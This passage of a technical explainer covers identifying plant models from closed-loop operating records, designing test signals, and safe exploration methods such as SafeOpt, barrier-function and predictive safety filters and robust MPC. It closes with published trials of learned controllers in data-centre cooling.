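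The sampling rate determined whether the constant-target records were usable. For a plant like this under a PI controller, with a simple model of the noise, the outside signal must have an order of at least 3 minus the number of rows that the delay spans. With a reading every 10 seconds, the delay spans three rows, so the disturbances alone are enough. With a reading every 30 seconds, it spans one row, so the outside signal must have an order of at least 2. In the simulation, the estimates did somewhat better than this rule predicts, staying accurate up to an interval of about 30 seconds without the step and about 50 seconds with it. A plant that stores only hourly averages loses the benefit of fast sampling.

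### Choosing a test signal

When the records contain too little information, engineers can add a signal. The simplest is a step, which moves an action or a target to a new level and holds it there. Operators can follow a step easily, but it has order 1 and so supports only small models. A pseudo-random binary signal (PRBS) jumps between two levels in a fixed sequence that looks random. *Interactive Closed-Loop System Identification Using ITCLI* (Rivera, 2014) uses a PRBS that software generates from a four-bit register. The register runs through 15 combinations before it repeats, spending 1.4 minutes on each, so a cycle lasts 21 minutes. A third option is to add a small random number to every action the incumbent takes, like the coin-tossing operator of earlier sections.

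The incumbent will respond to any of these signals. If somebody adds a constant one unit to the small room's action, the room warms by 1.67 degrees and the operator's rule changes its own action by -1.33 units. The net action settles at -0.33, so the feedback more than cancels the added unit. Rivera shows the general pattern with a simulated plant under MPC. An aggressive controller removes the slow part of a signal added to the action, so the data mostly describe the first moments of the plant's response. When the signal is added to the target, the same kind of controller exaggerates the fast part. A moderately tuned controller distorts the signal less. Engineers have run such tests on working plants. In one of Rivera's examples, a refinery column, they added the signal to the target for the fuel gas flow while the temperature loop stayed closed.

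In plants with several targets, it isn't necessary to vary all of them, as earlier sections explained. But Mišković, Karimi and colleagues prove in *Closed-loop Identification of Multivariable Systems* that varying an additional target never makes the estimates less accurate and usually improves them. This is because the information matrix is a sum with one term for each test signal and one for each source of noise, and no term can be negative. For an ARX model, every estimate improves. The proof assumes independent signals, disturbances that are unrelated across the measurements, and a model family that contains the true plant. The argument against varying every target is that doing so can harm the product.

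### How long a test takes

As shown earlier, with N rows, random nudges of variance s² and disturbances of variance σ², the estimate of b has variance σ²/(N s²). The table shows how many rows give a standard error of 0.1 if σ is 1 degree. This number depends only on the ratio of s to σ, so in a room with smaller disturbances, proportionally smaller nudges require the same number of rows.

| Size of nudges, s | Rows needed | Duration at one row a minute | Duration at one row every five minutes | Increase in temperature variance |
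|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40,000 | 28 days | 139 days | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 7 days | 35 days | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 42 hours | 9 days | 1% |
| 0.5 | 400 | 7 hours | 33 hours | 6% |

An engineer who can tolerate 6 per cent more variance gets the answer in a day and a half at the small room's pace. Nudges too small for anyone to notice take four and a half months, during which filters clog, seasons change and b may drift. The total disturbance to the room is the same for small and large nudges, because each row adds b²s² to the variance and the number of rows is 100/s², so the sum is 25 in every line of the table.

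A standard error of 0.1 is accurate enough for a fairly aggressive controller. The one-step design sets the gain to 0.8 + 0.7/b̂, where b̂ is the estimate of b, and the room becomes unstable only if b̂ falls below about 0.21. If the multiplier of 0.7 is known, an estimate that low, 2.9 standard errors below the true value, occurs in about one test in 600.

Average variance understates the effect of nudges on the extremes. In the small room, with disturbances spread evenly up to 0.6 degrees, nudges half as large as the disturbances are about 0.17 units. If the operator adds or subtracts this amount on a coin toss, the variance rises by 6 per cent, but the range in which the room is certain to stay grows by 14 per cent, from 2 degrees to about 2.3.

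### Designing a cheaper test

Traditional optimal experiment design sets a limit, such as the total power of the test signal, and looks for the signal that gives the most precise estimates within it. The least-costly design that Bombois and co-authors introduced in 2006 starts instead from the accuracy that the new controller requires. It then looks for the experiment that provides this accuracy while minimizing its duration, the loss of performance while it runs, or a mixture of both.

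Suppose the engineer of the small room wants to install a fixed gain of 2.2 and only needs to know that it will beat the operator's 0.8. The new gain's multiplier is 0.7 - 1.4b, which is smaller in absolute value than 0.7 for any b between 0 and 1. If the estimate of b comes out near 0.5, a standard error of 0.25 is enough to place b in that range with 95 per cent confidence. This takes 64 rows with nudges of 0.5 units, or 6,400 with nudges of 0.05, and both are less than a sixth of the corresponding row counts in the table.

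In larger plants, the design also sets the frequencies where the signal has most of its power. A controller that corrects slow drifts needs an accurate model of slow responses, so effort put into modelling fast ones is wasted.

Closed-loop experiments can also give more accurate estimates than open-loop ones when the variance of the output is limited, as Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975) showed in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*. The small room can't run in open loop, so this example uses a stable room with a = 0.9, the same b and disturbances of 1 degree, and limits the variance of the temperature to 6.

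| | No feedback | Feedback u = -x |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature variance from disturbances alone | 5.26 | 1.19 |
| Largest permitted variance of the nudges | 0.56 | 16.2 |
| Variance of the estimate of b, times N | 1.79 | 0.06 |
| Variance of the estimate of a, times N | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of the fan setting | 0.75 | 4.7 |

Without feedback, the disturbances use up most of the allowance. Feedback suppresses them and leaves room for much larger nudges, which reduce the variance of the estimate of b by a factor of 29. The estimate of a gets slightly worse, and the fans have to move six times as much. If the fans can only change by 2 units, most of this benefit disappears. Rivera likewise points out that a closed-loop test can match the accuracy of an open-loop test with less variation in the output, but needs a larger signal to do so.

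All these designs are partly circular, because the best signal depends on the plant that the test is supposed to reveal. Engineers usually start with a rough model, which may be badly wrong. Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2007) report an industrial case in which somebody fitted a 40th-order model to a plant that an integrator with a time delay described much better. They recommend making designs less dependent on their assumptions, and say that this often reduces performance relatively little when the assumptions are right.

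### Adjusting the test as it runs

Another way to avoid the circularity is to update the model after every row and use it to choose the next nudge. Hu and colleagues do this for linear plants under a known, fixed controller. The user limits how far the test may push the output from where it would otherwise have been. At each step, their method calculates the range of nudges that the current model predicts will respect this limit, then applies whichever end of the range adds more information. A value in between is never better, because information grows with the square of the nudge's distance from a certain point.

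Suppose the limit in the small room is 0.2 degrees, and earlier nudges have left the room 0.1 degrees warmer than it would have been. By the next step, 0.07 degrees of that warming will remain, so the new nudge can warm the room by up to 0.13 degrees or cool it by up to 0.27. With the correct b, the permitted range for the nudge is -0.54 to 0.26 units.

But if the current estimate of b is 0.1, the calculated range is from -2.7 to 1.3. A nudge of -2.7 would push the room 1.28 degrees below its undisturbed temperature, more than six times the limit. The method also limits the nudge itself, which would reduce such an error but not remove it.

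Both effects appeared in the simulations, which Hu and colleagues repeated 100 times. The plant ran under a PI controller with a target of 1, and the test started after 200 rows of ordinary operation. An ordinary PRBS often moved the output by more than 25 per cent of the target. The adaptive signal disturbed the output much less, even with no limit, and with looser limits its final models were about as accurate as those from the PRBS. But the output crossed the limits early in the test, before the estimates had settled, and these violations were larger with a limit of 12 per cent than with one of 20 per cent.

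They also simulated a plant with a delay long enough to make its ordinary records informative. Even then, the estimates converged much faster when the test was allowed to move the output by just 2 per cent of the target. Records that are sufficient in principle may contain far too little information in practice, as with the single step in the heated tank.

The method needs the existing controller's exact rule to predict what a nudge will do. It therefore suits a plant run by conventional software better than one run by operators who use their own judgement.

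### Learning while controlling

The tests described so far end before anyone designs the controller. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum described dual control, in which the controller keeps learning about the plant while controlling it. Each action influences the plant and also determines what the controller will know at the next step, so the best action has to balance both effects.

A controller that ignores the second effect can remain uncertain about how the fans affect the temperature. If v is the departure from the operator's rule, the next deviation is 0.7x + bv. When b is known to be 0.5, v = -1.4x removes the deviation. When b is instead estimated at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the v with the lowest expected squared deviation is only -0.7x, and with a standard deviation of 1.5 it is -0.14x. Greater uncertainty about the fans therefore leads to smaller departures from the operator's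 rule, which provide less information about the fans. A dual controller would accept a slightly worse temperature now to improve control later.

In principle, dynamic programming gives the exact solution by working backwards from the last step through every situation the controller could be in. Each situation includes the controller's current estimates and their uncertainty, as well as the state of the room. For the small room, this takes six numbers: the temperature, the estimates of a and b, and three numbers for their uncertainty. With 100 possible values for each, the calculation has to cover a trillion situations. A linear model of a server room with 80 state variables and 22 actions has 8,160 coefficients, before counting their uncertainty. Practical methods therefore approximate, most commonly by acting as if the current model were correct and adding some random variation.

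That crude recipe is hard to improve on for one standard problem, the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics. Mania, Tu and Recht proved in 2019 that once a model is reasonably accurate, the gap between the performance of the controller designed from it and the best possible performance grows with the square of the model's error. In the small room, overestimating b by 0.1 raises the temperature variance under the one-step controller by 1.4 per cent, and halving that error to 0.05 reduces the increase to 0.4 per cent.

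This lets us calculate how much to explore. Over T steps, nudges with variance s² add a control cost proportional to T s². The model's squared error after t steps is about 1/(t s²), which adds up over the whole period to a second cost of about 1/s², ignoring a logarithmic factor. The two costs balance when s² is proportional to 1/√T, and the total then grows in proportion to √T. A period 100 times longer therefore has only ten times the total cost, so the average cost per step falls to a tenth.

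In 2020 Simchowitz and Foster proved that no method can do fundamentally better across all plants of this kind. With n state variables and m actions, the lowest achievable extra cost grows as

√(m² n T)

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the plant, and the simple recipe achieves it. By this formula, a server room with 22 actions and 80 state variables pays nearly 200 times as much as a room with one of each. Extra actions cost more than extra sensors, since m counts twice.

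Random variation therefore scales near-optimally, but for a particular plant the constant factors can matter more than the scaling. Nudging all 22 actions equally wastes effort if the new controller will depend mainly on three of them. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson proved in 2021 that exploration aimed at the control task needs less data in several examples of the same problem, which agrees with the older work on least-costly experiments.

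Partial knowledge of the plant can remove most of the extra loss. Cassel, Cohen and Koren proved in 2020 that this loss grows only as a power of the logarithm of T when the controller already knows what the actions do and has to learn only how the plant evolves by itself. The same holds when the controller knows how the plant evolves but has to learn what the actions do, as long as the best controller uses all its actions. In the small room, for example, an engineer who knows either a or b can calculate the other from the operator's ordinary log.

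These theorems assume a linear plant that doesn't change, measurements of its full state, and a controller that keeps it stable from the first step. The incumbent can supply that controller. But the theorems measure performance as a sum of squares over the whole period, so a learner can meet the bound and still let the room pass 12 degrees once, early on, when its model is least accurate.

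## How can a plant be tested safely while its model is still uncertain?

To rule out such an early failure, an engineer has to know before each test how far the plant could move. That requires a limit on the model's error in the region the test will explore. If the engineer already had data from that region, there would be little reason to run the test. Ahmadi and colleagues pointed out that safe learning is impossible without prior assumptions, so every method for safe testing bases its limit partly on assumptions that don't come from the data.

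### One step at a time

Suppose a room is at 22 °C and must not exceed 25 °C. Unlike the small room, it settles at a new temperature after each change of fan speed. The engineer knows that the temperature rises by at most 2 °C for each 10-point cut in fan speed, where 100 points is full speed. The headroom is 3 °C, so a cut of up to 15 points is safe. The engineer makes the cut, waits for the temperature to settle, measures it and calculates the next cut.

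| Total cut (points) | Settled temperature | Headroom | Next safe cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.00 °C | 3.00 °C | 15 |
| 15 | 23.20 °C | 1.80 °C | 9 |
| 24 | 23.92 °C | 1.08 °C | 5.4 |
| 29.4 | 24.35 °C | 0.65 °C | 3.2 |

The temperature in this room actually rises 0.8 °C for every 10 points cut, so it would reach the limit at a cut of 37.5 points. Each step covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to that limit. Measurement errors make the steps shorter. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.2 °C, the first cut has to be 14 points instead of 15.

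Suppose the slope bound is wrong. Beyond a cut of 20 points, hot air flows back over the racks, and each further 10 points raises the temperature by 6 °C. The first cut still leads to 23.2 °C, which looks reassuring. The second cut, to 24 points, takes the room to 26 °C. An engineer who had replaced the cautious bound with the measured slope of 0.8 °C per 10 points would have gone straight to a cut of 37.5 points, taking the room to 34.1 °C.

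*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for estimating a slope bound from data don't suit this problem, because the trials they need must already be safe. The bound has to come from physics or a detailed simulation. Small steps offer some protection if the bound is wrong. With two-point cuts, the step from 20 to 22 points would have raised the temperature by 1.2 °C, three times what the bound allows, and the engineer could have stopped at 24.8 °C.

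### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, automates this procedure for noisy measurements. It is a form of Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of all earlier trials to choose the next one. Control engineers use it mainly to tune a controller's settings, running the plant for a while with each setting.

The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For each setting p, it gives an expected result μ(p) and an uncertainty σ(p), which grows with distance from the settings already tried. If results must not fall below h, SafeOpt accepts a new setting p' when some setting p that it already considers safe satisfies

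μ(p) - βσ(p) - L × distance(p, p') ≥ h

L is the slope bound, and β determines how cautious the method is. In the fan example, the result is the headroom, h is zero and L is 0.2 °C per point. SafeOpt considers the safe settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and it tries the most uncertain of them.

The guarantee holds only if β is large enough. In the theory, β is calculated from the norm, a number that measures how complicated the unknown function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers can't currently derive a bound on the norm from what they usually know about a plant. Implementations have instead set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated function with β = 2, and it tried at least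 one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs. The slope bound was correct in this experiment, so the failures came from the uncertainty estimate.

The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that constant values of β remain common. It also cites a case in which wrongly chosen settings of the Gaussian process itself led to safety violations.

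Fiedler and his colleagues propose an alternative called LoSBO, whose safety depends only on the slope bound and a limit on the measurement noise. It uses the safety rule from the fan example, and the Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to try. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) still use the norm but estimate it from data. Their guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of random functions that the algorithm generates. An engineer can't easily check this assumption for a real plant either.

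A more recent method does not require the norm, only that the engineer can generate random functions that resemble the unknown one. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* to tune two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm balances a rod. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees and the rod within 45. In 20 trials, the pendulum swung much less than at the start and never violated a limit.

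The experiment went better than its guarantee required. The researchers set the permitted probability of a violation at 10 per cent per trial. If violations were independent, a method that only just met this standard would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one violation in 20 trials. Each trial also started afresh, which isn't possible in a plant that runs continuously.

### Checking each action with a barrier function

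SafeOpt evaluates each setting over a whole run. A safety filter instead checks each action before it reaches the plant, and changes or blocks it if necessary. The filter can be used with any controller, including one that is still learning.

One type of filter uses a control barrier function, B(x), which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the form that Schoellig and colleagues describe, the filter requires

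B(next state) - B(present state) ≥ -α(B(present state))

where α limits how quickly the margin may shrink. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter applies the one closest to the proposed action.

Suppose the small room must stay no more than three degrees above target. Then the margin is B = 3 - x, and the engineer lets it shrink by at most half in each step. At one degree above target the margin is 2, so after the next step it must be at least 1 and the deviation at most 2 degrees. With the largest disturbance, 0.6 degrees, this requires 1.1 + 0.5u + 0.6 ≤ 2, so u can be at most 0.6. If a learned controller proposes slowing the fans by 1 unit to save power, the filter slows them by 0.6 units instead.

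The calculation depends on a and b. With the incorrect values a = 0.78 and b = 0.1, which fit the operator's log perfectly, the same condition allows any action up to 6.2. The filter would leave a proposed action of 4 unchanged, and the room would reach 3.1 degrees above target even without a disturbance. A filter that uses a model fitted to ordinary records can therefore let through the actions it should block.

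The actions also have to be strong enough to keep the plant within its safety limits. As an earlier section showed, fans that can speed up by at most 2 units may fail to stop the room from warming once it is more than 4 degrees above target. The filter can therefore enforce a limit of 3 degrees but not one of 5. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which applies barrier functions to automated laboratories, assumes that the control inputs can sufficiently influence the quantities that matter for safety, which may not be true during a runaway reaction.

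A barrier function also requires exact knowledge of the state, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) note in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*. If the small room's thermometer reads half a degree low, the filter receives a deviation of 2.5 degrees when the true deviation is 3. It then allows an action of -1.2, and the room's deviation can reach 3.3 degrees. The paper proposes a barrier function that tolerates such errors and reports tests of it in simulations.

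Some methods update the model while the filter runs. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) starts with a linear model, learns its error with a Gaussian process and adds a multiple of the remaining uncertainty to the safety condition. However, the learned error depends only on the state, so the effect of the actions still comes from the original model. In the small room, the engineer would have to supply the missing number, b. The optimization also has a slack term that lets the controller break the safety condition, with a penalty, when no permitted action satisfies it.

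*ORN-CBF* (2025) reports tests on real robots. A ground robot drove among randomly placed obstacles, ten times with each method, while a filter with a learned barrier function checked its actions 200 times a second. Model errors and noise sometimes pushed the barrier value slightly below zero, violating the barrier condition, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions. Safety therefore depended on the buffer being large enough for those errors.

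### Keeping a way back

Barrier functions are difficult to construct for nonlinear plants. A predictive safety filter avoids this difficulty by planning a safe trajectory at every step. It accepts a proposed action only if the model predicts that the plant can then stay within its limits and reach a small terminal set, where a simple backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely. Otherwise, the filter applies the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition.

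Operating records help here because they show where the existing operator has kept the plant safe. In the small room, the terminal set can be the range within two degrees of target, and the backup controller can be the operator's rule. The engineer can justify this choice without knowing b, but needs b to predict how the temperature will return to this range from outside it.

Under the true equation and the worst disturbances, running the fans 2 units faster brings the room back within two degrees in five steps if it starts no higher than 2.76 degrees. With twenty steps, the room can start as high as 3.70 degrees, but no number of steps is enough if it starts at 4 degrees. Longer plans therefore allow tests that let the room get warmer, but they also rely on the model for more steps.

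*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) identifies a weakness of designs that rely on a backup manoeuvre: they evaluate the learned controller only through that manoeuvre. A filter with a five-step return would block a test at 3 degrees even if the learned controller would bring the room back safely in eight steps.

In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) tested a predictive safety filter on a 23.2-tonne construction machine. They first fitted a neural network to recordings from the machine and used that network to train the controllers. The filter uses a simpler model to plan 3.75 seconds ahead, and the backup is to stop while holding the last steering command. At a steady 2 metres per second, the filter allows 3.3 metres for stopping, plus a margin for steering.

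To cover the simple model's errors, the researchers replayed logged commands followed by a complete stop and compared the predicted positions with the measured ones. They enlarged every obstacle by the largest error they found, and proved that the machine stays safe as long as its errors never exceed this margin. But the margin is only the largest error observed, and a wetter slope or a heavier load could produce a larger one.

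In the test, the researchers placed the planned path of the machine's centre only 0.75 metres from a corridor wall. The machine extends 1.5 metres to each side of its centre, so following the path exactly would have caused a collision. The filter kept the side of the machine about half a metre from the walls and then returned the machine to the path. This is strong evidence that the method can run on heavy equipment, but it comes from one production cycle. A loader can also stop, whereas a chemical reactor may have no equally safe state that it can reach within seconds.

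### Planning for every plant that fits

Robust MPC represents model uncertainty as a set of possible plants. It accepts a plan only if the plan respects the limits for every plant in the set and every disturbance within the assumed bound. The real plant is guaranteed to stay within its limits only if it is in the set.

The small room shows how this can make a test safe. All rooms that fit the operator's log have a multiplier of 0.7 under the operator's rule. Adding a nudge v to the operator's action makes the next deviation 0.7x + bv + w. Suppose that physics limits b to between 0.3 and 0.8, and that the room must stay within 2.3 degrees of target. In the worst case, the deviation approaches (0.6 + 0.8v)/0.3, so nudges of up to 0.11 units are safe in every room in the set. If the engineer knew that b was 0.5, nudges of up to 0.18 units would be safe.

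The engineer can now add or subtract 0.11 units at random and use the results to shrink the set. After a week of five-minute steps, the standard error of b is about 0.07. If the estimate is 0.5, adding three standard errors gives an upper limit of 0.71, which permits nudges of 0.13, so the nudges can grow, but slowly. The new limit is statistical, whereas the old one came from physics. Schoellig and colleagues warn that statistical limits can be overconfident if the assumed form of the equations is wrong.

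For a model with many parameters, checking every possible plant is usually impractical, so some methods check a sample. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy with an ensemble of neural networks and enforces the safety limit across all of them. Its hardware experiment compares this with enforcing the limit only on the ensemble's average, over 75 episodes and three random seeds. It measures violations by the energy lost in collisions with obstacles, so the equipment in this task can survive some violations. As earlier sections showed, the members of an ensemble trained on the operator's log can agree closely even when none of them describes the true room, and checking all of them then gives no protection.

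### Three hours of exploration in a data centre

Lazic and colleagues used a much simpler approach in a working Google data centre in 2018. They started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours, each fan speed and valve opening followed its own random walk, moving up or down by a random amount every 30 seconds.

Every fan and valve had to stay within a range based on historical data. The change in any one step was also limited, because large changes might damage the equipment over time. If there is no historical data, the suggested approach is to start with a narrow range and widen it gradually.

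These limits apply to the actions and don't guarantee a safe temperature. Each fan may stay within its usual range while the combination of fan speeds and temperatures is new. The random walk also ignored the temperature, which would be dangerous in the small room, where a one-degree deviation would grow to about 31 degrees in three hours with the fans at a constant speed. The approach suited a server floor that stayed within bounds for three hours without feedback.

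The researchers used the data to fit a linear model that predicted each measurement from the last five time steps. To reduce the number of parameters, they assumed that each sensor's readings depend only on nearby equipment and that similar locations follow the same equations. They then compared MPC using this model with MPC using two other models, running each for about a day. The costs in the table combine fan power and water use, in arbitrary units.

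| Data used to fit the model | Average cost, all data | Average cost when close to targets | Share of data close to targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 115.9 | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| 1 week of ordinary operating records | 116.6 | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| 3 hours of control without exploration | 139.9 | 140.4 | 87.9% |

The ordinary records contained 56 times as much data as the exploration, but the controller based on them kept the room close to its targets less often than the one based on exploration. Average costs over all the data were nearly equal. When the researchers compared only periods in which temperatures and pressures were close to their targets, costs were 3 to 11 per cent lower with the model from exploration in each of four combinations of water temperature and server load.

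For the third model, the controller chose the actions that were best according to its current model, without deliberate variation. This gave a wider range of actions than the ordinary records, but also the highest costs. The incoming water was somewhat warmer during this test, but even under similar conditions, costs were at least 18 per cent higher than with the first model.

The controller based on ordinary records still ran the room for a day. The limits on range and rate probably helped, because they also applied during control and restricted how far a wrong model could push the equipment.

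In a separate comparison, the controller based on exploration ran for a day with the same targets the existing PID controllers had used for a week. Its average cost was 18 per cent lower, though the PID controllers cost less when the water was cool and the servers lightly loaded. Chance could have affected the results because each model ran for only one day, which is also too short to reveal wear or seasonal changes.

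### Hazards that a gradual approach can miss

All the methods above extrapolate from the engineer's measurements to nearby conditions. They can fail if the plant changes abruptly, if harm appears later, or if a step can't be undone.

Near the edge of stability, a small change in a setting has a large effect. Suppose an engineer raises the small room's gain k in stages, and the fans have no speed limit. At each stage, disturbances of up to 0.6 degrees can cause a deviation as large as 0.6/(1 - |1.1 - 0.5k|) degrees.

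| Gain k | Largest possible deviation |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.6 degrees |
| 3.2 | 1.2 degrees |
| 3.7 | 2.4 degrees |
| 4.0 | 6 degrees |
| 4.1 | 12 degrees |
| 4.2 | Unlimited |

No finite bound on the slope holds all the way to a gain of 4.2, so a bound that is correct at low gains will eventually fail. A short trial can also miss the instability. At a gain of 4.3, each deviation is -1.05 times the previous one. Without disturbances, an initial deviation of 0.1 degrees grows to only 0.18 in an hour and takes more than five hours to pass 2 degrees. If operators or automatic protection stop such a trial early, the engineer may get no usable measurement of performance. The review of Bayesian optimization describes methods that learn from these failed trials, but they are suitable only where a failure is tolerable.

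A protective switch, like the one that turned off the chiller in an earlier example, gives no warning before it trips. The random functions in Tokmak et al.'s 2026 method can include jumps, but only if the engineer thinks to add them. Reading the chiller's manual is a better way to find such a switch than approaching it in small steps.

A test can miss slow damage if no sensor measures it. Roullier and colleagues found a possible cause of such damage when they simulated a simpler filter that corrected only the next command. The filter kept the loader clear of the first obstacle, but the loader never got past it because the speed command kept switching rapidly. Its average rate of change was about nine times that under their own filter. The loader still met the filter's definition of safe, but they warn that such switching can damage the actuators and transmission. An engineer can limit the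 rate of change, as Lazic and colleagues did, but needs to know in advance which movements cause wear.

Some chemical reactions can't be brought back under control once they pass a certain point. In a simple textbook model, the rate of heat production grows by a factor of 2.7 for every 10 °C, while the rate of heat removal grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and its coolant. Suppose an engineer warms the coolant in steps of 0.5 °C and waits for the reactor to settle each time. The reactor settles first at 5.4 °C above the coolant, then at 6.1, 7.1 and 9.3. After the next half-degree step, the reactor can't settle at any temperature, and the reaction runs away.

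The growing response is a warning, but the last safe measurement comes only one step before the runaway. Once the runaway starts, cooling the reactor again may not stop it, because the reaction is producing heat faster than the coolant can remove it. An engineer can find this point beforehand by measuring the reaction's heat in a small laboratory sample, and keep the plant's tests well away from it.

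## What have learned controllers done in real plants?

In the 2018 Google experiment, each controller ran for about a day. A few groups have since let learned controllers run working plants for weeks or months. The published results are mostly good, but they don't all support the same claim, because the controllers learned from very different data. Only one of the detailed industrial accounts describes a controller trained solely on records from the conventional controllers it replaced.

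### Two server rooms in China

Zhan and colleagues worked in a large commercial data centre in China, in two rooms whose servers run a video-sharing website. Room A's log had roughly 180,000 rows, one every five minutes for about 20 months. Room B's had about 140,000 rows over 15 months. PID controllers had set the fan speeds and valve openings throughout, and staff had seldom changed the temperature targets, so the recorded settings lay in a narrow range. The researchers trained only on these records, without a simulator.

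The researchers built two kinds of prior knowledge into the model. The model is a graph neural network, which passes information only along links that the designer chooses. Each cooling unit and each sensor is a node, and they linked sensors to their neighbours and to nearby cooling units. Such networks apply the same weights at many nodes, so variation in one unit can help the model learn about another. The researchers also used the symmetry between the small room's two banks of fans, which had a similar benefit. In both cases, what the model learns from one unit may not apply to another if one of them is worn.

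The other addition is time-reversal symmetry. The network turns the state and the action into internal codes, z and v. One part of it, f, predicts how z will change over the next step. Another part, g, starts from the next state and predicts the change backwards. Training penalizes the squared size of

f(z, v) + g(z + f(z, v), v)

which is zero when a step forwards followed by a step backwards returns to the start. Zhan and colleagues justify this by the principle that physical laws stay the same when time runs in reverse. Heat flow is an awkward example, since warm and cold air that have mixed never separate again. But the penalty requires only that the learned backward model undo the learned forward one.

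In the small room, this requirement can't replace excitation. When the room is one degree too warm and the action is -1.36, the true model predicts a change of -0.58 degrees, and its backward version predicts +0.58 from the resulting state. The false pair (0.78, 0.1) predicts -0.36 and then +0.36. Both models have a penalty of zero, because any linear model with nonzero a has an exact inverse. In a flexible network, the penalty can still reveal unfamiliar actions for which f and g are no longer consistent. It works much like disagreement within an ensemble, and it fails in the same way if f and g make matching errors.

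The policy is also trained pessimistically, to maximize the predicted long-run reward minus both the squared distance from the recorded action and the symmetry penalty. In their experiments, the researchers tuned only the weight on the reward and found that raising it within reason could save more energy.

The controller is penalised for high temperatures but has no hard temperature limit. For each sensor in the cold aisles, the reward subtracts a multiple of ln(1 + exp(T - 25)), where T is the temperature in °C and 25 °C is the data centre's limit. This expression is 0.05 at 22 °C, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at 26 °C. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty may not ensure safety under some special conditions.

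### From four cooling units to all of them

The data centre's operator at first let the learned controller run only four cooling units in each room, while PID controllers ran the rest. After good results, the operator let it run six, and finally all 11 in Room A and all 10 in Room B. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
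|---|---|---|---|
| PID on all units | Parts of two days in May | 4.32 to 4.42% | 6.03 to 6.04% |
| Learned, 4 units | Parts of three days in May | 3.62 to 3.68% | 5.16 to 5.19% |
| Learned, 6 units | Six days in September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Learned, all units | 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours in October and November (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

By this measure, efficiency improved by 14 to 21 per cent. The experiments lasted more than 2,000 hours in total, and the researchers observed no violation of the temperature limit. Every unit was under learned control for only about 80 of the hours in the table.

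The 21 per cent figure compares a day in November with a day in May. The researchers matched the server loads, but other conditions may have differed. Two further tests make a seasonal explanation less likely. In each room, the researchers compared the hours before and after the learned controller took over all the units. The ratio fell significantly while the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable. In Room B, the learned controller also ran four units for two weeks in June, followed by two weeks of PID control in July. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, and both types of controller kept the cold aisles below 25 °C.

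The savings cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. Cooling typically takes 30 to 40 per cent of a large data centre's energy, and chillers, pumps and towers outside the rooms use most of that. In Room A, the saving was about 0.9 per cent of the servers' energy use. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted work to the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no significant change in pump speed or incoming water temperature, but they did not publish the chillers' energy use.

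The controller may have achieved this without departing far from the settings in its records. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing every fan by 5 to 8 per cent saves 14 to 21 per cent of the fans' energy. The researchers wrote this formula into the reward, so the controller only had to learn from the log how fans and valves affect temperature.

A controller whose model was wrong about the effect of its actions on temperature could still save energy in a room that cautious PID settings had overcooled. In a 48-hour comparison, however, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the learned controller, which is evidence that it did not simply use up spare cooling, although the two periods were six weeks apart. The paper reports the model's prediction errors but does not test whether the model gets the effect of a single fan or valve right.

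The controller had several safeguards, most of them simple. The researchers inspected its proposed actions before connecting it, and each command to a cooling unit was the average of its latest five outputs, which prevented sudden jumps. At first, the units still under PID control could compensate for some of its mistakes. That protection ended when the learned controller took over the whole room, and the paper describes no automatic switch back to PID.

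### Two methods that broke the limit

Operators of a production data centre won't tolerate overheating just to compare control methods, so Zhan and colleagues built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They collected 61 days of records there, about 43,000 rows, and lowered the temperature limit to 22 °C to make the task harder. Each method then controlled the cooling unit for six hours at each of three server loads.

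Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and a method called CCA used less energy but broke the temperature limit. CCA's failure is not surprising, because it was designed to learn by trial and error and here had only a fixed log. CQL's failure is more informative, because it is one of the methods that are pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. That pessimism was not enough to keep the temperature down, even though CQL's data had more varied loads and control settings than the production rooms could have supplied. The researchers' own method was the most efficient of those that stayed within the limit.

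Six hours is a short test, and results varied in another experiment in the same room. When the researchers multiplied the weight of the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10, the energy ratio changed by up to about 5 per cent, but in no consistent direction. At high load, the controller with the strongest penalty used the least energy. Differences of a few per cent between methods could therefore be due to chance, although chance is a less likely explanation for repeated violations.

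### When the records taught the model to ignore the actions

An earlier project had much more trouble with such records. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by Google, DeepMind and Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The controller ran the chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning, at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

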